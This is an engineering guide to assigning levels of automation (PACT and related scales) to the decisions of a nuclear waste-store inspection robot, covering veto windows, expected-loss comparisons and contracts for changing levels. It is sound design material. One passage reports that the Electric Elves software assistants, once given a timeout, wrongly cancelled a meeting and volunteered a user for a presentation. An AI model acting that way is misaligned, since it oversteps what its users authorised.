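Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published their ten-level scale in 1978 in a study of undersea teleoperators, a type of robot, whereas PACT began with aircraft. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the scale in 2000. In their version, the computer offers no help at level 1, a complete set of options at level 2, a few options at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. It acts and then informs the person at level 7, informs them only if asked at level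 8, and informs them only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

PACT's levels 3 and 4 match levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale almost exactly. On both scales, the computer needs the operator's approval to act at the lower of these two levels, and at the higher it acts unless the operator objects. Sheridan and Verplank's longer scale makes finer distinctions below and above this pair. In the cockpit demonstration, the computer offered the pilot two routes to a diversion airfield and recommended one of them. It also suggested dropping the external fuel tanks, with no alternative. PACT classes both kinds of advice as Advisory, while the longer scale can distinguish a choice of two from a single suggestion. PACT's Automatic level is closest to Sheridan and Verplank's level 8, because the pilot receives information on performance only if he requires it.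 PACT has no counterpart to their level 10, since the pilot can always interrupt. The longer scale has no separate level for PACT's At Call, where the operator decides whether the computer gives advice at all.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that one scale was not enough. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Save (2014), writing in an air-safety magazine, explains why this matters for air traffic control. Cameras extend what a controller can monitor by showing a distant runway, while an aircraft's automatic brakes carry out an action in place of a person. Likewise, software that predicts the risk of a conflict between two aircraft supports analysis, and finding the best way to resolve the conflict is a separate job.

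For the inspection robot, the four stages would be measuring the charge, estimating how far it will last, choosing whether to return, and driving back. PACT is mostly concerned with the last two. It has no level for a display that reads "enough charge for another 200 metres", which automates the analysis fully but recommends nothing. The nearest level is Advisory. This gap matters when the estimate is wrong, for example because the battery has aged and will last only 80 metres. The operator may then choose badly at any of the six levels, and the PACT level doesn't show that the choice depended on the robot's estimate.

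### Scales for whole vehicles

The other scales engineers are likely to meet grade something larger than a task. A US working group began developing Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) in 2003. The National Institute of Standards and Technology led the work, although *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* attributes it to NASA. ALFUS scores a system on the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. Only the measure of independence resembles PACT. Two robots that turn back by themselves, one on the smooth floor of a store and the other in a collapsed building, could both be at PACT level 5 for that decision, but ALFUS would score the second higher because its surroundings are harder.

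SAE J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, is the scale most people know from discussions of driverless cars. It grades a driving feature, such as a motorway pilot, taking into account the conditions in which the feature is meant to work. At levels 1 and 2 the feature helps with steering, speed or both, and the driver must watch the road. At level 3 the feature does all the driving in limited conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4 the feature still works only in limited conditions, but it can bring the car to safety without help. Level 5 removes the limits on conditions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarises the main division as one of primary control, which the human has at levels 0 to 2 and the automation at levels 3 and 4.

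The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale for systems that use AI, although it has described levels of autonomy in general as unsettled. Its 2024 guidance has three levels, each in two parts. At level 1 the system assists a person, with information at 1A and with decisions at 1B. At level 2A the system carries out actions under a person's direction, and at 2B it decides and acts while a person supervises. At level 3A the person steps in only when the system raises an alert, and at 3B there is no human supervision. EASA's scale is closer to PACT than SAE's is, because it defines each level partly by the authority left to the person.

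The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation into four unnumbered categories. Like PACT, it starts from the principle that designers automate specific tasks rather than the whole aircraft. Assistive automation helps a pilot who performs the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over. Alternative automation needs no monitoring while it runs, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot can still do the task. With autonomous automation, the pilot has no means of performing the task.

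PACT's top level, Automatic, ranks lower among the FAA's categories than its name suggests. In Taylor and colleagues' table, the pilot monitors the computer at this level, so it counts as Supervised. The FAA has two categories above Supervised, and in one of them the pilot cannot take over.

### A conversion table and where it fails

The table below gives the nearest equivalents. It leaves out ALFUS because a single task cannot show how complex a robot's missions are.

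| PACT | Sheridan and Verplank | Stages the computer may perform | SAE J3016 | EASA AI level | FAA category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Commanded | 1 | None | 0 | None | None |
| 1 At Call | 2 to 4, but only on request | The first two, and suggesting an action | None | 1A or 1B | Assistive |
| 2 Advisory | 2 to 4 | The first two, and suggesting an action | 0, for warnings | 1A or 1B | Assistive |
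| 3 In Support | 5 | All four, with approval before the last | None | 2A | Supervised |
| 4 Direct Support | 6 | All four, unless stopped | None | 2B | Supervised |
| 5 Automatic | 7 to 9 | All four | 0 to 5 | 2B or 3A | Supervised or Alternative |
| No equivalent | 10 | All four, with no way to interrupt | None | 3B | Autonomous |

The SAE column is nearly useless because a car with a task at PACT level 5 can be at SAE level 0, 1 or 4. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead without asking, so that task is at PACT level 5, while the driver does all the steering at PACT level 0. SAE grades the combination 1. A robotaxi steers and brakes without asking, so both tasks are at PACT level 5, but its SAE grade is 4. The two vehicles differ in who has to watch the road, who deals with a failure and where the car is allowed to drive, and PACT records none of these. Even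 a car at SAE level 0 can have automatic emergency braking, which is at PACT level 5 because it does not wait for the driver's approval.

Two systems can also have the same SAE level but different PACT levels. Suppose one car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it, while another announces the change and makes it unless the driver cancels. The first is at PACT level 3 for that decision and the second at level 4. If a distracted driver doesn't respond, only the second car changes lanes. Both cars are at SAE level 2 if the driver has to supervise the road.

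The table in *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* shows how converting between scales can go wrong. It puts scales for cars, aircraft, ships and spacecraft side by side under "unified" levels. Unified level 2, at which a system performs control functions while a human supervises continuously, includes both partly automated cars and remotely controlled ships with a crew on board. But a person on shore may be steering such a ship by hand, which would be level 0 on PACT. The car and ship levels share a number only by coincidence, because the maritime scale rises as people leave the ship and the car scale rises as people stop driving.

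Levels can be converted safely from one scale to another only for a single task and only if both scales grade authority, as with PACT's levels 3 and 4 and Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6. In other cases, it is better to examine the task and apply the silence test than to look up an equivalent level.

### Whether PACT is used for cars

The same web page states that PACT is "also used in the automotive industry for autonomous vehicles", but names no manufacturer, model or standard that uses it. The nearest reference, under the PACT figure, is to the ATI report, which is about civil air transport. The page's section on cars uses only SAE's levels, which it calls the industry standard, and the page's conversion table does not include PACT.

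The claim therefore has no visible support. It may have come from confusing PACT with SAE J3016, since both scales run from 0 to 5, with a person in full control at the bottom and a machine at the top. PACT can be applied to a car, as in the lane-change example, but "level 3" in a document about cars probably refers to SAE's scale, on which the feature drives and the person stands by. At PACT level 3, the machine may not act until the person approves.

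### The objection to numbered levels

Some experts would rather abandon levels altogether. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the department's studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they were little help in designing systems. It thought they focused on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together, and that they implied a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission.

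Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues went further a year later in "The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'". Two of the myths they list are that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels are a sound scientific basis for planning its development. They distinguished a machine's ability to look after itself from its freedom from outside control, since a robot can have a lot of one without the other. For example, the inspection robot may be completely free to return to its dock but unable to climb the ramp that leads there.

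Some published scales are open to these criticisms. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) defines a level 3, Partial Automation, at which ground software acts on faults without human approval but must submit plans for the whole mission to people for approval. One number therefore covers two opposite arrangements. On PACT, dealing with faults would be at level 5 and planning the mission at level 3. Level numbers also leave out the surroundings. In *Autonomous vehicles reassessing levels of autonomy*, a contributor to the trade publication TransportXtra asks whether the definitions should separate restricted environments from open ones. The first fully autonomous service he remembers is London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987. It reaches only grade 3 on the railway scale because a member of staff always travels on the train. That grade does not show how much easier it is to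 run a vehicle on rails than in traffic.

PACT avoids part of this problem because it grades one task at a time and lets the level of each task change during a mission, so it does not imply that a vehicle has a single, fixed level. Its definitions also describe what passes between the computer and the operator, which the Defense Science Board found missing elsewhere. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* describes a scheme that likewise defines its levels separately for flying, navigating, communicating, managing systems and making command decisions. The FAA also considers broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" unhelpful for setting requirements, and notes that a large task like navigation may need to be broken into smaller ones.

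Bradshaw's distinction is harder to answer, because PACT grades only freedom from control. A robot at level 5 is allowed to act without approval, but the level is no evidence that it will act well. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* draws a related distinction between levels of autonomy, which set out the roles of people and machines, and levels of readiness, which describe technical maturity. If a product's turn-back function goes from level 3 to level 5, a managing director may think the robot has improved, although the only change is that people no longer check its decisions.

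One remedy is to keep the autonomy level but report other facts alongside it. In *ARC*, the autonomy scale, which runs from teleoperation at A0 to open autonomy at A5, is one of five dimensions of a robot's permission to work. Two of the others, how closely the robot comes into contact with people and whether it continues to learn, can each limit the level of autonomy it may have. For example, a robot that physically assists people cannot have a high level, because it may lack the understanding of the situation that a live human supervisor provides. *ARC* also offers no route to approval at A5, on the grounds that the evidence cannot yet support it.

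Grading tasks separately can miss how they affect one another. Suppose that turning back is at level 3 and choosing the next container is at level 5. The robot proposes to return, but the operator is busy and doesn't answer. The robot keeps choosing containers without asking, and the next one may be farther from the dock. Each level is reasonable by itself, but together they let the robot use up the charge it needs to get home while it waits for permission to go. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict how they will behave together in time to intervene. A list of PACT levels does not show these combinations, so somebody has to check, for every task that waits for an answer, what the robot will do in its other tasks in the meantime.

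## Choosing a level for each decision

To assign PACT levels, a team first breaks the mission into tasks, then marks the key decisions and records six facts about each one. Next, it checks whether the operator would have time to answer, and compares the likely loss if the robot acts without an answer with the likely loss if it doesn't act. An assessor who disagrees with a level can then find the entry that led to it.

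### Breaking the mission into tasks

The sorted list of functions shows what the robot does. A task network adds the order of the tasks and how they depend on each other. It is a diagram with a box for each task and arrows to the tasks that can follow it. For the waste-store robot, the main sequence is leaving the dock, driving along an aisle, inspecting a container and choosing the next one. From there, one arrow goes back to driving along an aisle and another goes to returning home. Stopping at obstacles and correcting for wheel slip run in parallel with all the driving.

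In the Cognitive Cockpit, the software tracked the mission's tasks in a similar way and listed each as pending, active or completed. Taylor and colleagues mark a "key decision point" in their storyboard just after the fuel leak, when someone has to choose how to get the aircraft back to safe airspace. Several tasks depend on that choice, including climbing to 20,000 feet, steering for the diversion airfield and preparing a towed decoy. The mission plan set re-routing at level 2.

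A decision is key if a wrong outcome would endanger people, the robot or the mission. In the waste store, key decisions include turning back, driving past a container that sticks out into the aisle, and responding to a suspected leak. Choosing the next container is borderline because one poor choice wastes a few minutes, but repeated ones could leave a whole row uninspected.

### Delegating by plays

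A long mission has too many tasks for an operator to set a level for each one. Taylor and colleagues let the pilot set levels for single tasks or for groups of related tasks, which they called scripts or plays. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of "Overfly target", a play that sends an uncrewed aircraft to photograph a place. An operator can call for the whole play and let the software work out the details, command one part of it, or give the waypoints one by one.

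Miller describes delegation as handing over a task, some resources for doing it, and some authority over how to do the task and use the resources. That authority can vary within a play. In one of his examples, the software needs approval for its plan to get an aircraft airborne, has full authority over the flight to the target, and may only recommend how to take the photographs.

For the waste-store robot, a useful play would be "inspect row C". The operator approves the row once, and the robot then chooses the order in which to inspect the containers. The play should also state which resources the robot may use. For example, the robot may use up to 40% of its charge on the row but must ask before it opens a shielded door that other machines use. Miller gives a similar military example, in which a subordinate may use its own company's aircraft freely but must ask before using the battalion's.

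Miller also allows for default levels set by policy or by what is feasible. Under the rules of engagement he cites, a person must always approve the release of weapons, however good the software is. If people cannot inspect a system's individual flight-control commands, the software must have authority over those commands. A team should write down these fixed levels first, because later calculations cannot change them.

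### Six entries for each decision

The next table records two of the robot's key decisions. The figures are invented.

| Entry | Turning back to the dock | Driving past a container that sticks out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong action | Low: two containers wait for the next round | High: the robot may get stuck or damage the container |
| Harm from no action | High: the robot runs out of charge and someone has to recover it | Low to moderate: the rest of the aisle goes uninspected |
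| Reversibility | Good: the robot can turn round again | Poor once the robot is in the gap |
| Time available | Several minutes | No limit while the robot stands clear |
| Demonstrated competence | 300 proposals, of which 6 were wrong | 40 proposals, of which 2 were wrong |
| Quality of the link | 1 second each way, with gaps at the far end | 1 second each way, steady |

A single "risk" score would hide the main difference between these decisions. Both can end with a stranded robot, but in one case the danger comes from acting and in the other from failing to act. If the operator is silent, the robot should therefore wait in the first case and act in the second.

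Published lists of criteria partly overlap with these entries. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues at NASA and two contractors, lists time criticality, uncertainty, expertise and complexity, and treats the reliability of the link as one source of uncertainty. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), writing mainly about software assistants in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, argue that rules for transferring control must allow for reversibility, the system's permissions and whether a person is available. Reversibility deserves its own entry because it determines whether a late veto is useful. An operator who stops the robot ten seconds late loses a little charge if it was on a return, but may have to abandon it if it was in a narrow gap.

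The entry for competence should describe how well the robot makes this particular decision in the conditions where it will be used. A long record of good driving is not evidence that the robot can judge gaps. A small sample can also make a robot look more reliable than it is. If it judged 60 gaps without an error, and the gaps were independent and typical, its true error rate could still be almost 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

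### A time budget for the veto

A veto or an approval is useful only if the operator has time to respond. Suppose the robot announces an action and the message takes 1 second to reach the console. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice it and 10 to judge it, the stop command takes 1 second to reach the robot, and the robot takes 1 second to halt. The veto window must then be at least 1 + 4 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 17 seconds.

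An announcement 20 seconds ahead is enough for an operator with one robot, but an operator who may be busy elsewhere for 15 seconds needs 32. Those 15 seconds are a modest allowance, since noticing and judging a message from a second robot would alone take 14. The 30-second window in the earlier example of turning back is more than enough for an operator with one robot, but 2 seconds too short for the busier operator. The budget should also use times that nearly all operators can meet, because if the 10 seconds for judging is a median, half of all judgements will take longer.

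One remedy is a longer window. This does little harm when the robot has time to wait, as it does when it turns back with charge to spare. It doesn't work when the hazard arrives before the window closes, and it doesn't work well when the robot has to announce the action while still moving. At half a metre per second, the robot covers 16 metres in 32 seconds, and the aisle may have changed by the time it gets there.

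Another option is level 3 with a safe hold, a state in which the robot can wait for the operator's answer without harm, such as standing clear of the gap with its motors off. The operator then has no deadline. But some robots have no safe hold. An aircraft burns fuel while it circles, and even the tracked robot absorbs radiation while it stands beside a container. A waiting robot can also block the aisle for other machines.

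Some decisions need level 5 because it removes the wait for the operator. The robot detects obstacles a metre away, which gives it 2 seconds at half a metre per second, and the link delay alone would use all of that time. Without a veto window, the safety case has to rest on evidence about the robot, which is usually the most expensive kind to produce. Choosing level 5 because there is too little time for a veto is therefore reasonable only if someone will pay for that evidence.

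Sakakeeny and colleagues apply the same reasoning to keeping aircraft apart. When each remote pilot has one aircraft and there is plenty of time before a possible conflict, air traffic control has the main role. The remote pilot takes over that role when there is less time, and the aircraft takes over at the last moment. If each pilot has several aircraft, software on the ground replaces the pilot at the middle stage. If the link fails, the aircraft has the main role from the start. They based this allocation on reasoning rather than a trial, and they do not specify when relying on the pilot stops being safe. A time budget can at least put a lower limit on that point.

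### When the operator does not answer

Where the budget allows both levels 3 and 4, the choice depends on what happens if the operator stays silent, since the robot then acts at level 4 but not at level 3. Let *q* be the chance that the robot's proposal is wrong, *W* the loss from a wrong action, and *M* the loss from omitting a right one. At level 4, silence leads to an expected loss of *qW*. At level 3, it leads to an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*M*, because the robot misses every action that would have been right. Level 4 is better when

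*qW* < (1 − *q*)*M*

For the gap beside the container, losses can be measured in hours of staff time. The robot has misjudged 2 gaps in 40, so *q* is 0.05. Freeing a stuck robot and checking the container would take 100 hours, so *W* is 100 and the expected loss at level 4 is 5 hours. If the rest of the aisle can wait for the next round, *M* might be 4. The expected loss at level 3 is then 3.8 hours, so level 3 is better. If the containers beyond the gap are overdue and someone would have to make a special trip, *M* might be 10. The expected loss at level 3 is then 9.5 hours, so level 4 is better. The two levels are equal when *M* is about 5.3.

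This comparison leaves out the cases in which the operator answers, which is valid only if operators answer equally often at both levels and are right when they do. Both assumptions are doubtful. An operator who approves requests without reading them will let wrong proposals through at level 3 as well. A request for approval may also attract more attention than an announcement. Suppose operators miss 10% of messages at level 3 and 20% at level 4. With *M* at 10, the expected loss per proposal is 0.95 hours at level 3 and 1 hour at level 4, so level 3 now has the lower loss.

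"Answer" also needs careful definition, because an operator who agrees at level 4 has no reason to press anything. The relevant failures to answer are those of operators who never considered the proposal. Counting keypresses would overstate these failures, because it would include operators who considered the proposal and agreed.

A further assumption is that the robot is no more likely to be wrong when nobody answers. In a real store, the far end may have both the worst radio reception and the worst lighting. The robot would then misjudge more gaps where the operator can't correct it, and the *q* estimated from its overall record would be too low.

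An expected-loss calculation also counts a 5% chance of losing 100 hours as equal to a certain loss of 5 hours. That is tolerable for staff time but not for a serious injury or a release of radioactive material. For such outcomes, the team should rule out action without approval, whatever the calculation gives. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk et al., 2026) proposes a "hard-locked" setting for uncrewed naval boats that prevents anyone from switching a critical task to autonomous execution during the mission. However, the paper's "human-approved" mode also lets a boat act when a visible countdown expires. That is PACT level 4, so a boat locked to this mode could still take a critical action that nobody had approved unless the countdown were removed.

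### Rules for handing a decision to a person

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) reviews four simpler rules that researchers have proposed for adjustable autonomy, in which a system varies how much it decides for itself. All four are sensible, but each fails in at least one case in the waste store.

| The robot hands over the decision when | Where the rule goes wrong |
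|---|---|
| The expected benefit of asking exceeds that of acting alone | The team needs figures for the person's accuracy, the chance of a reply and the cost of waiting, and may have to guess them |
| It is highly uncertain | It asks about two equally good containers, where the choice hardly matters |
| A wrong decision could cause significant harm | It may wait for an answer while the harm from doing nothing grows |
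| It lacks the competence to decide | The operator may be no more competent, for example if the same blurred picture is all there is to go on |

The rules can also conflict on a single decision. At the gap, the robot is 95% sure of its judgement, so it would probably proceed under the uncertainty rule but have to ask under the harm rule. The expected-benefit rule is the most complete, because it can include everything covered by the other three. It is also the hardest to apply honestly, since a small change in a guessed figure can reverse the result. For most robots, a practical compromise is to use harm and competence to decide which levels are allowed, and expected loss to choose among them.

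Mirsky and colleagues point out that escalating a decision to a person is ineffective if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer. The robot's request should therefore include the information the operator needs to judge it. At the gap, the robot should accompany "Proceed?" with the measured clearance and a picture.

Scerri and colleagues also objected that all these rules assign a decision once, with no later change. They learned this from the Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that scheduled meetings and found speakers for their research group at the University of Southern California. In early tests, an assistant that needed its user's decision would wait indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant acted alone. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when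 its time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. In PACT terms, the team had moved from level 3 to something close to level 4 without asking how good the assistants' decisions were.

Their solution was to plan a sequence of steps, such as asking the user, postponing the meeting to gain time, asking again and only then acting alone. They calculated the expected value of each sequence. For a plan that asks a person and gives control back to the machine after a time *T*, the value is

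∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*)[*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *C*(*t*)] d*t* + (1 − *P*(*T*))[*Q*ᵣ(*T*) − *C*(*T*)]

Here *p*(*t*) describes how likely the person is to answer at time *t*, and *P*(*T*) is the chance of an answer by time *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ᵣ are the expected quality of the person's and the machine's decisions, and *C* is the penalty for waiting. The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the rest of the expression covers those in which the person does not. The comparison of *qW* with (1 − *q*)*M* includes only the cases without a timely answer.

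Postponing a meeting serves the same purpose for an assistant as a safe hold does for a robot. Suppose 30% of requests at the gap get no answer within the normal window. A ten-minute hold uses the equivalent of 1 hour of staff time and reduces the unanswered share to 5%. With *M* at 10 and the other figures unchanged, the expected losses per request are as follows.

| What the robot does without an answer | PACT level | Expected loss in hours |
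|---|---|---|
| Drops the proposal when the window ends | 3 | 0.30 × 9.5 = 2.85 |
| Drives past when the window ends | 4 | 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 |
| Holds for ten minutes, then drops the proposal | 3 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 9.5 = 0.78 |
| Holds for ten minutes, then drives past | 4 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.55 |

The hold saves more time than the choice between levels 3 and 4 does. With it in place, requiring approval adds less than a quarter of an hour per request, a delay most operators of a nuclear store would probably accept. But a hold needs a limit. One of the Electric Elves postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule left out the nuisance to everyone else.

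The later version of the system ran around the clock for months and made many thousands of these decisions. Scerri and colleagues judge that it made them sensibly. Users still wanted to overrule its expected-benefit calculation in particular cases, so the researchers added fixed constraints that could forbid or require an action.

### Levels for the inspection robot

The procedure gives the following levels for the waste-store robot, with one operator who may be supervising other machines.

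| Decision or function | Behaviour | PACT level | Main reason | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the round at a set time | Fixed | 3 | Staff may be in the store, and a delay is harmless | The robot stays in its dock |
| Following a taught aisle | Fixed | 5 | The operator has already approved the round | It continues |
| Stopping at an obstacle | Fixed | 5 | There are only 2 seconds to act | It stops |
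| Correcting for wheel slip | Adaptive | 5 | The corrections are too small and frequent to review | It continues up to the 15% limit, then stops and reports |
| Choosing the next container | Autonomous | 5, within an approved row | A poor choice usually costs minutes | It goes to the container it has chosen |
| Turning back to the dock | Autonomous | 4, with a 60-second window | Not returning is much worse than returning early | It returns |
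| Driving past a container that sticks out | Autonomous | 3, with a safe hold | A wrong action is costly and hard to undo | It holds for ten minutes, then leaves the aisle |
| Backing away from a suspected leak | Autonomous | 5 | The liquid may be moving, and a false alarm costs little | It backs away and raises an alarm |
| Approaching a suspected leak to measure it | Autonomous advice, with the operator driving | 2 | The robot has no record of judging leaks, and contamination is hard to undo | It stays away |
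| Freeing a stuck robot | Remote control | 1 | The operator needs to concentrate and can ask for clearances | It stays still |

The response to a leak needs two rows in the table because a single level would either delay the retreat or let the robot drive into the liquid. Choosing the next container is at level 5, but the operator should see a list of neglected containers after each round, because the operator could not tell from any single choice that the robot was avoiding a row of containers.

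The table also needs rules for conflicts between rows. While the robot waits for a veto on turning back, it must not set off for another container. If its charge runs low during a ten-minute hold, the return takes priority. Stopping at an obstacle takes priority over both.

These are default levels for normal conditions. If nobody is at the console overnight, the return function needs evidence good enough for level 5. The operator can also agree in advance to other levels for particular circumstances, and to the triggers for switching to them.

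### Common errors

The simplest mistake is to give the whole robot one level. At level 3 this robot would have to ask before stopping at an obstacle, and at level 5 it would drive up to a leak unasked. Van Tuijn and colleagues began with uniform levels for their boats. They built one interface in which software proposed tasks and a person selected them, and another in which software pursued goals and a person could intervene afterwards. Two naval experts tried both as the time pressure increased, and neither interface was better throughout. The researchers then mixed the levels, and two more experts supported the mixture. Four people are too few to settle much, but the result is what we would expect from the recorded harms and times. The researchers also list a drawback, that operators may lose track of who controls what when levels are mixed.

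Another error is to set levels by what the technology can do. If the robot can steer through a gap without help, a developer may put that decision at level 5, treating the need to ask the operator as a defect that better software has fixed. But the robot's competence is only one of the six entries. With the same software, the same gap could justify level 5 beside an empty shelf and level 3 beside a corroded container. Teams also make this error when they leave the operator whatever the machine can't yet do, without checking whether the operator has time to do it.

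A cautious team is more likely to ask for too many approvals. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests burden users. Suppose the robot visits 40 containers in a four-hour round and asks for approval before approaching, photographing and leaving each one. That is 120 requests, or one every two minutes. An operator with three robots gets one every 40 seconds. If each takes 14 seconds to notice and judge, the requests would take up 35% of the shift, and nearly all would be routine. The operator would have good reason to start pressing "approve" without reading, and the request about the narrow gap would look much like the rest. If the operator instead approves each of four rows as a play, the three robots send 12 routine requests in four hours, and a request about a gap is unusual enough to notice.

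## Setting the rules by which levels change during a mission

A default level can stop being suitable during a mission. If the waste-store robot loses its radio link, for example, nobody can veto its return to the dock. The operator's contract specifies in advance what happens in that case.

### The parts of a contract

A usable contract has five parts. Taylor and colleagues' chaff-release contract in the Cognitive Cockpit has all of them.

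| Part | What it settles | Chaff release |
|---|---|---|
| Default level | Who decides in normal conditions | 5 |
| Permitted alternatives | Which other levels the task may move to | 4, 2 or 0, but not 3 or 1 |
| Trigger | What measured condition changes the level | Less than 30% of the chaff remains |
| Notice | How the operator learns of the change | "About to chaff" replaces "Auto chaff" |
| Query and override | How the operator finds out the reason or reverses the change | The pilot can look up the stored terms and overrule changes on an automation page |

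This contract probably gives the pilot a chance to stop an unnecessary release because wasting chaff matters more when the aircraft is running out. In the demonstration, the task dropped from level 5 to level 4. Chaff is released at both levels if the pilot does nothing, so the change gave him a veto without adding work. At level 2 or 0, the chaff would not have been released unless he acted. Anyone reviewing a contract should look first for changes that cross the line between levels 3 and 4, because they reverse what happens when the pilot does nothing.

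The permitted levels need not be consecutive. Taylor and colleagues do not explain why they left out levels 3 and 1, but releasing chaff may take only one press of a button. If so, authorising the computer to release it (level 3) would be no less work for the pilot than releasing it himself on the computer's advice (level 2). At level 1 he would have to ask for advice while a missile was approaching.

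The chaff example gives one trigger for three possible levels and does not specify which level applies when 29% of the chaff remains. A robot's contract should pair every trigger with a single level. Remaining chaff is also easier to use as a trigger than most quantities, because the system can count it and the number never goes back up. Most other triggers, such as signal strength or an operator's workload, are harder to measure and can cross a threshold many times in an hour.

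### Who may change a level

PACT allows four ways of setting a level. The operator can keep a preferred default from one mission to the next, or select a level while planning a particular mission. During the mission, the operator can change the level directly. The cockpit's designers expected pilots to do this with switches on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or spoken commands. The computer can also change the level under rules the operator has already agreed to.

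*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), calls automation static if its level stays fixed, adaptable if the operator adjusts it and adaptive if the system adjusts it. Adaptable automation leaves the choice to pilots but gives them an extra task when they may already have too many. Adaptive automation removes that task but depends on the system measuring the situation or the pilot correctly.

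Changing a level is itself a decision, so it can have its own PACT level. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight-simulator testbed with manual, dynamic and automatic modes. In the manual mode, the pilot decides when to hand over control. In the dynamic mode, the software recommends taking over and the pilot accepts or refuses, which puts the change at level 3. In the automatic mode, the software takes over when predefined criteria are met, which is level 5. The designers would allow the software to bypass the pilot when time is short, but their preliminary study did not include the automatic mode.

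In the Cognitive Cockpit, the computer also made the agreed changes at level 5, telling the pilot about them and letting him overrule them. That is reasonable for a change that gives the operator more say. For the inspection robot, the level for choosing containers could drop automatically from 5 to 3 when a camera degrades. Raising the level for driving past a protruding container from 3 to 4 should need the operator's approval, because at level 4 the robot would drive into the gap if she said nothing.

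### Where the triggers come from

Three modules supplied the triggers for changing levels in the cockpit. One of them, the Situation Assessment Support System, monitored the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions, using rules and facts that engineers had collected from experts. It was meant to detect disorientation from signs such as an unusual attitude, unexplained loss of height or a flight path towards the ground. By 2002 the team had demonstrated the system's advice only for defensive aids and re-routing, and still had to gather the expert knowledge for dealing with an impaired pilot.

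The Cognition Monitor estimated the pilot's state from his brain's electrical activity, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, along with where he was looking, how he moved the controls and how hard he said the work was. It also took account of cockpit conditions, since a racing heart means something different in a hard turn. Its estimates included visual and auditory load, stress, alertness and what the pilot was trying to do.

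The Tasking Interface Manager tracked the mission plan and compared it with the output of the other two modules. This comparison matters most when the pilot is disoriented without knowing it, because he may be calm, talking normally and working on the planned task, and his heart rate does not reveal his disorientation. The evidence is that the aircraft is losing height although neither the plan nor the pilot's actions call for a descent. A pilot who knows he is disoriented gives much stronger signs, such as staring at his instruments and correcting his flight path, and one who has blacked out stops moving and speaking.

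A robot's designers can often use simpler measures. The inspection robot's diagnostics and map can show its situation, and its task list can supply the plan. For the operator's state, the console could record how many messages are open and how long ago she last pressed a key. These measures are much cheaper than recording brain activity and easier for an assessor to check, but they cannot show whether a silent operator is absent or reading.

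### The disorientation storyboard

In Taylor and colleagues' storyboard, the fuel leak has just forced the pilot to choose a new route. He asks for the details, and the computer advises him to climb to 20,000 feet, steer a heading of 200 degrees and prepare a towed radar decoy. When he asks why the aircraft has a height limit, the computer explains, but he doesn't act on the advice. He also hasn't responded to an earlier suggestion that he consider dropping the external fuel tanks.

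The modules now hold three pieces of evidence. The pilot's gaze has stayed on the route display, and the Cognition Monitor estimates a high visual load and some stress. The climb, the turn and the decoy are all still on the list of pending tasks. The aircraft is also losing height, having begun the segment at only 100 to 300 feet above the ground. A pilot studying a map could easily account for the first two, but the loss of height makes them look like disorientation. The contracts he agreed before take-off then take effect in the following order:

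1. Flight control moves from level 1 to 2, so the computer can offer advice without being asked. It announces the change and says "Check altitude", and the pilot acknowledges.
2. Ground-collision avoidance moves from 2 to 3. The computer says "Check flight plan", and the pilot accepts.
3. The pilot looks at the route advice again, starts the climb, turns to the new heading and deploys the decoy. The Tasking Interface Manager infers that he is following the plan.
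4. Electronic countermeasures, such as jamming, and flares both move from 3 to 4, because the new route crosses another missile battery's range and the pilot's capacity seems reduced.
5. The missile-avoidance manoeuvre moves from 3 to 2 because fuel is short.
6. An automation page displays the changes to the defensive aids. The pilot asks for the reason and receives the answer "Reduced pilot capacity – SD countermeasure", where SD stands for spatial disorientation.

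The first two changes could not have saved the aircraft if the pilot had ignored both messages, because neither system could act without him. An unaware pilot is safe only if the contract contains another step for when he doesn't respond. The storyboards for worse disorientation raise flight control further, but Taylor and colleagues give no height or time limit that would trigger each step.

The answer at the end is also incomplete. Reduced capacity explains why the levels for jamming and flares went up, but the level for the avoidance manoeuvre went down because of the fuel. A pilot who relied on the answer might expect more help with the manoeuvre when he was about to get less. An explanation should give the trigger for each change.

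Taylor and colleagues' plans for the three kinds of disorientation start from progressively higher levels, as though the pilot were getting worse.

| System | Unaware pilot | Aware pilot, trying to cope | Pilot unable to overcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
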